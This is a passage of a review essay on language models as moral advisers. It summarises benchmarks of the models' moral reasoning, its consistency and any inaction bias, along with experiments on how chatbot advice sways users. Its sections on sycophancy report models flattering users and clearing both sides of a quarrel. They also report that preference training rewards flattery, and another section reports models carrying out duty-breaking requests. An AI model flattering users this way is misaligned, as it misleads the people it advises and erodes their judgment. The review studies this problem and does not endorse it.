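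The assistant is less neutral between values than Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest. By warning users who depart from common opinion, it would put more pressure on unpopular views. In a society that accepted slavery, it would have questioned abolitionists harder than slaveholders. Builders could test for bias by having people defend opposite sides of an issue and comparing how hard the assistant presses them. But equal pressure isn't always appropriate, since someone defending cruelty deserves tougher questions than someone opposing it. The builders would therefore have to make a moral judgment about which positions are doubtful.

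The method also suits some people better than others. Klincewicz's John might give consistent answers to every question and never hear that he is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's tired surgeon has little time for a dialogue. A long series of questions might only help Sliwa's wedding couple find the excuse they were looking for. Lara and Deckers acknowledge that better reasoning won't necessarily make people act on their conclusions.

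## How current language models do when their moral advice is tested

People need to know how good a machine's moral judgment is, whether they take its word on a moral question or only let it question them. No such machine existed to test in 2016, but researchers have since given language models thousands of dilemmas to see whether the models notice what matters, give the same answer twice, agree with people and make a good impression. The newest models in these studies came out in the first half of 2026, and AI companies have released stronger ones since. Many of the studies used models from 2024 or 2025, so their exact figures are out of date.

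### Noticing and weighing what matters

The most encouraging result comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which found that Claude Opus 4.6 could name 89% of the considerations that experts in moral philosophy had listed for a set of dilemmas, and GPT-5.4 could name 88%.

They were responding to a less favorable study, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It had 53 experts write 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Each criterion describes one thing that a good answer should do or avoid, and another language model checks whether an answer meets it. On half of the dilemmas, *MoReBench* graded the reasoning of 14 models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On average the models met 81% of the criteria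 about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores were almost unrelated to how well they did at math or programming.

Zhu and Lazar object that the experts wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and that a good essay leaves out minor points. So they had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' checklists these covered, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

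| Model | Coverage by its checklist | Score for its essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more moral considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify what is morally relevant. But a weak model may also score well on this test by listing many general considerations without understanding the case very well. The difference between strong and weak models is much clearer in the essays.

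The models' checklists also included many points that the experts missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only the experts made. But much of the difference came from points about framing the problem fairly or suggesting practical steps. On consequences, harms and benefits, each side made about 900 points that the other lacked.

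Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the results. The average essay score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 out of 100. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but vaguer criteria are also easier to meet. The new version barely distinguishes the tiny Gemma 3 4B, which scored 89, from GPT-5.4, which scored 90.

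It is hard to say what score a good human adviser would get. Chiu and colleagues had experts write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and even the answers they meant to be good averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. A score well short of perfect is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. The models' low marks for weighing considerations are still a concern, because naming considerations is the easier part of giving advice. Flora could have a list of everything that bears on her lunch and still not know how much a chicken's suffering should count against a farmer's income.

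Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, designed a test for the kind of assistant that Savulescu and Maslen or Lara and Deckers had in mind. The model starts from a broad value, works out what that value requires in the situation, and checks the likely consequences of each option against it. To advise the woman whose brother is in prison, it might reason that honesty requires her not to leave her mother guessing, then consider what would happen if she said nothing. Galatolo and colleagues tested only open models, all now old, and found large differences between them. The models were especially weak at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when the premises don't strictly imply one. Skeptics of written rules think good moral judgment consists largely of such reasoning.

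### The same dilemma told differently

An adviser shouldn't change its answer because someone has rearranged the question. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4) pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description showed a violation of a different value, such as fairness, loyalty or sanctity.

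The researchers wanted to know whether the answers were transitive. If a model judges a betrayal worse than an insult, and the insult worse than a theft, it should also judge the betrayal worse than the theft. If it calls the theft worse, no ranking fits its answers, and no set of weights like those in Savulescu and Maslen's adviser could fit them either.

Each of the five models went through 12 sets of comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's answers at least leaned the way a single ranking would imply. In only 8 did the model follow a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the looser test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved physical harm from the worst kind of wrong to the second least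 bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people give a similar ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the sets that went into it. A study that reports only averages can therefore make a model look far more principled than it would to any one user. Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and read their choices from the probabilities of the first word, so chatbots that think before answering may do better.

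Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used longer and more realistic cases, drawn from 2,939 posts on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now superseded (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B), classified each conflict as the fault of the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or as unclear. The researchers then changed how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed.

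| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the model judged the same text again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A remark that supports or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the developer's part of the prompt | 22.5% |
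| No instructions, so the model just responds to the story | 55.0% |

Small edits to the story changed the model's verdict no more than asking again did, but changing the point of view had a large effect. More than half of the verdict changes caused by altering the story were switches between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

In one post, a man had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", leaving his behavior unchanged, and three of the four blamed him. DeepSeek's reason was that he should have respected her autonomy.

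These figures set a minimum on how often the models were wrong, whatever the true moral theory is. If a retelling changes nothing that matters morally, different verdicts on the two versions can't both be correct. The models gave different verdicts in about 24% of the retellings, so at least about 12% of their verdicts across the two versions must have been wrong.

The argument assumes that the retelling changed nothing that matters, which isn't quite certain. The question in the original posts was whether the narrator was an "asshole", while in one of the new versions it was whether the narrator was "at fault", and a person can be at fault in a small way without being an asshole. The verdicts also overlap somewhat, since "everyone is at fault" and "the narrator is at fault" can both reasonably describe the same quarrel. The true minimum may therefore be lower than 12%. But the same argument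 applies to changing the order of verdict and explanation, where about 23% of verdicts changed even though the story and the possible verdicts stayed the same.

Models that explained first were more likely to spread the blame or say that no one was at fault. This may be an improvement, as people also tend to see more sides of a quarrel once they have to describe it. The inconsistency shows that some of the verdicts were wrong, but not whether those given before or after the explanation were better.

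The test without instructions is the closest to how ordinary people use the models. In this test, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict. They gave no verdict in 21% of cases. The 55% in the table is a rough figure, because a second model translated these free answers into verdicts and human checkers agreed with each other on only 66% of such translations. Still, forcing a model to choose a verdict is evidently a poor way to predict what it will tell someone who just describes their problem.

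Longer reasoning didn't make the verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models built to reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of their verdicts changed. The models rechecked their conclusions most often on the cases where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those cases were the hardest.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold up. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' judgments match people's well when the question is asked in some languages and poorly in others.

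Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard questionnaire about moral values, then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. The questionnaire scores didn't predict the advice, so someone choosing a model as an adviser would learn more by giving it a few problems than by asking about its values.

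### A preference for doing nothing

Some inconsistencies are random, but others push advice in one direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models' answers favored inaction more strongly than people's did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. If someone has discovered that a colleague is stealing, a bias toward inaction would lead a model to answer "no" to "Should I report her?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?", while a bias toward "no" would lead it to answer "no" to both.

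In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that Cheung and colleagues used only 13 pairs of cases to measure inaction. Their own set has 218 pairs. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, your friend can kill it humanely and is waiting for you to tell them to. In the second, your friend is about to kill it unless you stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to "Will you have your friend do it?" and no to "Will you stop your friend?" Someone who answers no to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

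Lee and colleagues tested eight models, most of them now old. Gemma 3 12B answered no to both questions in 55% of the cases, GPT-4o-mini in 45%, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, in 16.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it answered yes to both in another 23%, so it contradicted itself in 29% of the cases, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-27B. In all three model families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model had less of this bias.

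These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because Lee and colleagues chose difficult cases. They had a model play the part of five moral theories and kept the cases where the theories disagreed. In a random sample from the full pool, the average rate was 17% instead of 30%. Doing nothing also always meant answering "no", so the study can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no. Cheung and colleagues had found both biases, so some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be a habit of saying no.

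The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. It fell when the model had to state a relevant moral principle or reason step by step before answering. It rose when the model gave a first answer and then argued against it, perhaps because the first answer was often "no" and the model found reasons to return to it. But the first two methods also made some models answer "yes" to both questions more often.

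Models show a related kind of caution when they give advice about relationships. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared four inexpensive models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit advice forum. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did, but were much less likely to tell anyone to leave. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial, well-liked comments talked about leaving, often because of abuse or threats. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did on these posts.

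This comparison probably overstates the difference, since van Nuenen chose the 153 posts because the human replies favored leaving. Commenters on the forum are also known for telling people to break up, and van Nuenen doesn't treat their replies as a standard of good advice. They assume, for example, that the person can afford to leave. But an adviser that recognizes someone is in danger and then suggests better communication has given bad advice, however sympathetic it sounds.

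### Agreement with people

Leading models now agree with people on short cases about as often as people agree with each other. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 cases, with questions such as whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority judgment in 88% to 89% of cases. Two of the human judges agreed with each other 88% of the time.

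Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models that called an act wrong to choose their reasons from ten principles, including harm, honesty and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one chose. The average overlap was 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that people and models can agree on a verdict for different moral reasons. This is also true of two people, whose reasons overlapped only slightly more than those of a person and a model. The models differed more clearly from people in how similar their reasons were to one another's.

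Agreement is much lower in the cases where people want advice. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 real dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. Models may have memorized the original posts, so the researchers rewrote them and kept only those that a model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. They asked each of ten models, all now superseded, to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared how often the model and the people found the behavior acceptable. If 60% of people accept it and the model does so every time, the difference is 40 percentage points.

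The average difference was about 25 points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. Models matched people closely when at least 90% of the people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points because they usually repeated the same answer, most often "acceptable". Someone who asked about a divisive problem would have got a one-sided answer with no sign that others disagreed.

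The models' explanations also relied on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22%, compared with 5.5% for people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human answers came from thousands of commenters, each of whom might also rely on a few values. But a narrow range of values matters more in a model, because one model can advise millions of people. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving models sets of values that people often mention on the same topic, which improved the match with human judgments by 64%.

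Newer models still express too little doubt. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study that compared leading models with people on the Duke group's question of which patient should get a kidney. The models prioritized very different characteristics from those people prioritized, and they rarely expressed indecision, so their advice would tend to hide the close calls that the Duke group's coin flips were meant to reveal.

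### Different models, different answers

The answer also depends on which company's model someone asks. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Benedict Brady gave leading 2026 models a hundred difficult requests, such as one from a sales executive who wants confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 carried out almost anything. GPT models mostly went by what the user wanted and avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behavior the most when its instructions favored duties or consequences. Brady tested what models are willing to do rather than what they would advise, but the differences probably affect their advice too. Other language models did the scoring, so their moral leanings may have influenced the results.

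The only figures on advice are for older models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in 2025 that models agreed little with one another about everyday dilemmas, though each was fairly consistent with itself. In their 2026 study, pairs of the four models gave the same verdict on 63% to 77% of the forum posts, averaging 71%. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so on average at least 14% or 15% of a pair's verdicts were wrong, with the same reservation about overlapping verdicts.

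Someone who knows that models sometimes disagree can quickly put a moral question to two chatbots. If their verdicts differ, the question is probably harder than either answer made it seem. Agreement is less informative, because models learn from similar texts and may make the same mistakes.

### How people rate the advice

People who read models' moral advice tend to like it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. They could also identify the computer's evaluations more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed. It may have failed because its answers seemed better than a human's. This result supports the inventors' worry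 that resembling a human was too low a standard.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, now superseded, with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column written by a philosopher. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Other researchers sometimes describe such findings too broadly. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), for instance, mentions research showing that people perceive models' advice as superior to that of "professional ethicists", but the 2025 study found only a slight advantage over one columnist.

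A newer model, GPT-5, has done well by a more detailed standard. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), it averaged 89 out of 100 on 14 criteria taken from three moral theories, while people averaged 74. The difference was largest for practical wisdom, which Aristotle's followers thought a machine would lack. GPT-5 scored 79 on it and people scored 59.

None of these ratings measures whether advice is correct. Even a reader who rates advice as "correct" is reporting that they agree with it. If most people in Flora's country wrongly think that lunch raises no moral question, they will rate "order whatever you like" highly and the correct advice poorly.

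People also tend to rate answers higher when they are clear, polite and balanced, qualities that have little to do with being right. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, which favors the same qualities. A columnist who tells a reader that she has behaved badly may be right and still seem less thoughtful than a chatbot that presents everyone's point of view. Someone who follows pleasing but bad moral advice may never find out that it was bad.

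Researchers could make ratings more informative by planting mistakes. They might remove the most important fact from an otherwise good answer, or change its conclusion to contradict the reasons given, and see whether the ratings fall. If readers didn't notice, their approval of a model's ordinary advice would be very weak evidence that the advice is good.

### What the results mean for the 2016 positions

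Most of these tests measure agreement. Some compare a model's verdicts with a majority's, ratings measure whether readers agree with the advice, and *MoReBench* measures whether a model mentions what experts would mention. Experts' agreement is better evidence of correctness than a crowd's if experts know more about morality, which Sparrow and others deny. Tests of consistency don't rely on anyone's moral judgment, but they can only prove that a model is sometimes wrong, since a model that always blamed the narrator would pass them all.

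Researchers have tested fidelity least, although it is the kind of reliability Giubilini and Savulescu wanted. The closest test is a 150-case part of *MoReBench* in which models had to reason according to a particular moral theory. They averaged 66% of the possible score for Kant's ethics, 65% for utilitarianism and 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28% and a Qwen3 model 75%. So a utilitarian might have done reasonably well with a model's advice in 2025, but an Aristotelian would have had to choose the model carefully. Few people hold a textbook theory, though, so a better test would record a person's values, have a model advise her on a real decision, and ask her later, when she had thought it over, whether the advice followed from those values.

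The skeptics of the top-down approach were right that a machine could learn to pick out moral considerations without anyone writing a theory into it, and even small models do this fairly well. But the defenders of written rules were right that such a machine would lack consistency. Horty's default logic gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same facts, rules and priorities, while having to explain themselves first could change the tested models' verdicts. Using a language model to translate stories into facts for a rule-based system wouldn't fully solve this, since the model might record different facts if a different narrator told the same story.

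The results are mixed for those who wanted machines to learn from human judgments. Conitzer and colleagues had said that such a machine could either predict people's judgments, including their inconsistencies, or make coherent judgments of its own. The models tested so far do neither very well in hard cases. They don't reproduce how people disagree, and their own answers are inconsistent with one another.

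Stating a principle first made models less biased toward inaction, which gives modest support to hybrid approaches. The method is a simple version of what Allen described people doing when they compare their reactions with their principles. Nobody has shown that it also makes the advice more correct.

The results also fit the view of philosophers who would use a machine without deferring to it. Models are better at listing what matters than at weighing it, and their verdicts depend too much on how the question is worded. On this evidence, Flora would do better to ask a chatbot what to consider before ordering than what to order. If she does want a verdict, she should describe the choice in two ways and see whether the answer changes.

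## What AI moral advice does to the people who receive it

A chatbot whose verdict depends on how a question is worded would do little harm if people ignored it, but advocates of moral advisers hoped people would listen. Giubilini and Savulescu expected good advice to help users act on their values and rethink them, while critics expected dependence or manipulation. Researchers have since run experiments relevant to both predictions.

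### Following advice from a machine that contradicts itself

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them along with a trolley problem. In one version, the participant could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

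In both versions, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. Advice attributed to a human-sounding "moral advisor" reversed the majority's view about pushing the stranger. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so both groups should have reported similar views about what they would have thought without it. Instead, each group's reports leaned toward the advice it had read. Many of the 80% may still have been right, since advice changes only some people's minds.

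This was an early experiment with an early chatbot, and its sample has a weakness. Krügel and his co-authors recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember advice have probably paid more attention to it than most. People may also be easier to persuade about trolley problems than about a quarrel in their own family.

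Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended the experiment in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, and it also affected some non-moral decisions. It didn't change every judgment, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who worry a lot about making mistakes were easier to influence, whether or not they trusted AI.

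In these studies, people read a single piece of advice from a stranger. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, instead studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months of a course. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then imagined a war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would result in about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would result in about four million.

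After the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human. When the same assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again, with 16 returning to their original answers.

This looks like obedience, but each recommendation pointed to something that matters, and some cadets may have been thinking it over. Also, no group reconsidered without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

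If chatbots influence people this easily, a software update could shift moral opinion without anyone intending it. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper suggests that users and the chatbot could reinforce each other's leanings, as the model learns a leaning from people and repeats it to them as advice.

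### Taking the user's side

ChatGPT's answers to trolley problems swayed people both for and against sacrificing one person to save others. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them or take their side, encourages people to think well of themselves.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models for sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face by validating her feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting her description of the problem. It can also side with her in a conflict, whichever side she is on.

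The researchers took 3,027 ordinary requests for advice that people had already answered and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5 and others now superseded. A model's score is the share of its replies with a given feature minus the share of human replies with that feature.

| Feature of the reply | Models | People | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% | 50 |
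| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 |
| Accepts the user's description | 88% | 60% | 28 |

These figures don't show that the models gave bad advice. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. A friend can acknowledge that you are hurt and still tell you that you were wrong. In one of the *FIGS* experiments, deliberately cold replies scored well on ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check on whether they validated the user's feelings appropriately.

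ELEPHANT's test of taking sides avoids this problem because the model can only answer that the user is or isn't at fault. Cheng and her co-authors took 1,591 conflicts in which readers of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" had sided with the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both narrators they weren't at fault in 48% of the conflicts.

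This number could reflect leniency rather than flattery. A model that cleared narrators at random 70% of the time, regardless of who was asking, would clear both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of conflicts. The models also had no way to answer that nobody was at fault. Whatever the cause, two sisters who separately ask about the same quarrel have a good chance of both hearing that they did nothing wrong.

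People who use the ordinary apps may get more sycophancy than published tests suggest, because researchers usually test models through the developer interface (API). Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT's Reddit tests on four newer models through both the apps and the API. The table shows how often each was sycophantic across all four behaviors.

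| Model | Developer connection | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Some of the difference could be warmth, since companies may instruct their apps to be friendly. Warmth can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT also cleared both sides of a conflict 24 percentage points more often in the app. DeepSeek cleared both sides less often in its app (43% of conflicts) than through the developer connection (82%). Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the apps were responsible.

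### Less willing to apologize

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, then read a reply that either defended or criticized them. Readers had judged the post's original author to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

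Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who had received support and people who had received criticism.

| Experiment | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | -1.45 |
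| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | -0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Participants rated the supportive replies higher in quality and were more inclined to use the same adviser again.

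A warm tone had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The verdict changed their minds, which supports the objection in *FIGS*. Making a chatbot colder without changing its verdicts would probably achieve very little.

No participants in the experiments talked to a neutral adviser, which is an important gap. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues quote the instructions for the live chats. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The supportive chatbot approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models did, so it was fairly realistic. But the difference between the groups could come from support making people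 stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both.

Nobody had established who was at fault in the live conflicts, so some of the people whom the critical chatbot made more willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because participants were defending behavior that most readers had condemned. In all three experiments, the researchers asked about people's intentions immediately afterwards and didn't find out whether anyone in the live chats later made up with the other person.

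The researchers say they left out a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval. If that is generally true, it is a problem for companies that want their chatbots to stay out of moral disputes. A user who describes how she treated her sister and gets a balanced list of considerations may conclude that she did nothing wrong.

### Influence without much trust

Klincewicz hoped that people would trust a machine's moral arguments more than another person's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested something close to this with 642 people and 20 letters to the New York Times column The Ethicist. Before one group saw any advice, they asked it whether the letter writer should prefer to hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The group chose the human expert 73% of the time.

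A second group read the columnist's answer and one by GPT-4, with labels, and preferred the columnist's 53% of the time. A third group, which saw no labels, preferred the columnist's 46% of the time. So people liked the machine's advice much better than they had expected to, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. GPT-4 had also been given a sample of the columnist's writing to imitate. The effect of the labels is easier to interpret, and they reduced GPT-4's share of preferences by about seven percentage points.

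People can trust an AI less than a person and still be influenced just as much by its advice. In one of their experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the replies more highly, but the replies affected their judgments just as much when they thought an AI had written them.

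Klincewicz therefore seems to have been wrong about people in general, though he might still be right about someone like John, who could resent being corrected by another person. He was right that it matters whether an adviser seems unbiased. In the same experiment, support for the user's side had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Many participants in these studies called the supportive AI "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. Klincewicz wanted to use an AI's reputation for impartiality against John's racism, but that reputation would help a flattering AI just as much.

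### Warnings from moral psychology

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) anticipated some of this a few months before ChatGPT came out. One of its objections to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, which the two later accepted, was that people's values aren't fixed. Someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may come to care much more about racial justice than she did when she set up her adviser. If she doesn't notice the change or forgets to update the settings, the adviser will keep basing its advice on her old values.

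They also point out that deciding whether to take moral advice is itself a moral judgment, open to the same biases the machine was supposed to correct. People tend to accept information that suits their outlook and find fault with the rest. If they do the same with advice, the machine becomes a form of "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A machine that learned from which advice its users accepted would make this worse, because it would gradually stop giving unwelcome advice.

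That is close to how chatbots became sycophantic. In their work on ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data that developers use in training rewards sycophantic replies.

The evidence that people reject unwelcome advice is weaker. Krügel's participants and Tossell's cadets followed advice in either direction, so people evidently don't just accept advice they already agree with. However, they had nothing at stake. In the experiments on conflicts, the effect was smallest when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect if people are harder to persuade about their own lives. But those discussions were live chats, which differ from written replies in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

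People can also get the answer they want by choosing whom to ask. Liu and her co-authors borrow an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest whose views he knows, he has already half decided. Someone who has learned that one chatbot usually gives answers she likes is in the same position. She can also rephrase her question until she gets the answer she wants.

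Their remaining worry is "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. A good mentor eventually steps back, but nothing prompts a machine built to give advice to do so. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on 690 made-up requests for a verdict on an everyday conflict, and none ever refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the others more often discussed the conflict without giving one. Ayad and Mitra fear that such replies encourage people to rely too much on chatbots, but they studied only the replies, not the users.

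Liu and colleagues argue that deskilling is a risk but don't test this with an experiment. To test it, researchers would have to give some people an adviser for months, then take it away and compare their judgment with that of people who never had one. The cadets' three months with an assistant weren't such a test, because the assistant helped with military tasks such as checking targets, and the researchers measured its influence rather than the cadets' skill.

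An adviser that asks questions might avoid some of these problems, and Liu and her co-authors prefer Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant for that reason. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes scholars who want AI advisers to encourage reflection rather than give answers. The experiments give this idea some indirect support. Replies that took the user's side were less likely to mention how the other person saw the conflict, so an adviser that asked "How would your sister tell this story?" might make people less sure of themselves without telling them they were wrong. Researchers could add such an adviser to the live chats and see whether people became more willing to make amends.

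### Good advice with bad results

An adviser's verdict can be right and still leave people worse off. Suppose a man misses his sister's birthday because his train was canceled, and she is upset. He asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong, and it correctly tells him no. If he hadn't asked, he would have felt vaguely guilty and called her. Now he waits for her to call him, and they don't speak for months. Whether he was to blame had little to do with whether he should call her.

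Advice can also be accurate but too weak. In the Reddit threads that van Nuenen studied, people's replies used language telling or allowing the poster to act about five times as often as language validating the poster's feelings. The models' replies used validating language about four times as often as language about acting. A woman whose partner threatens her may read that her fear is understandable and that she deserves respect. Both statements are true, but they may not lead her to leave him.

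Bad advice may do no harm. If a chatbot tells Flora to order the chicken because farm animals don't feel pain, she may know better and ignore it, or look the question up and learn something. Giubilini and Savulescu similarly hoped that surprising advice would make users reconsider their principles. But people are least likely to question bad advice when it flatters them.

To learn how an adviser affects people, researchers would have to find out what people did next and what they thought of it later. They can't tell by grading the adviser's answers or asking users whether they liked them.

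### Which advisers would flatter?

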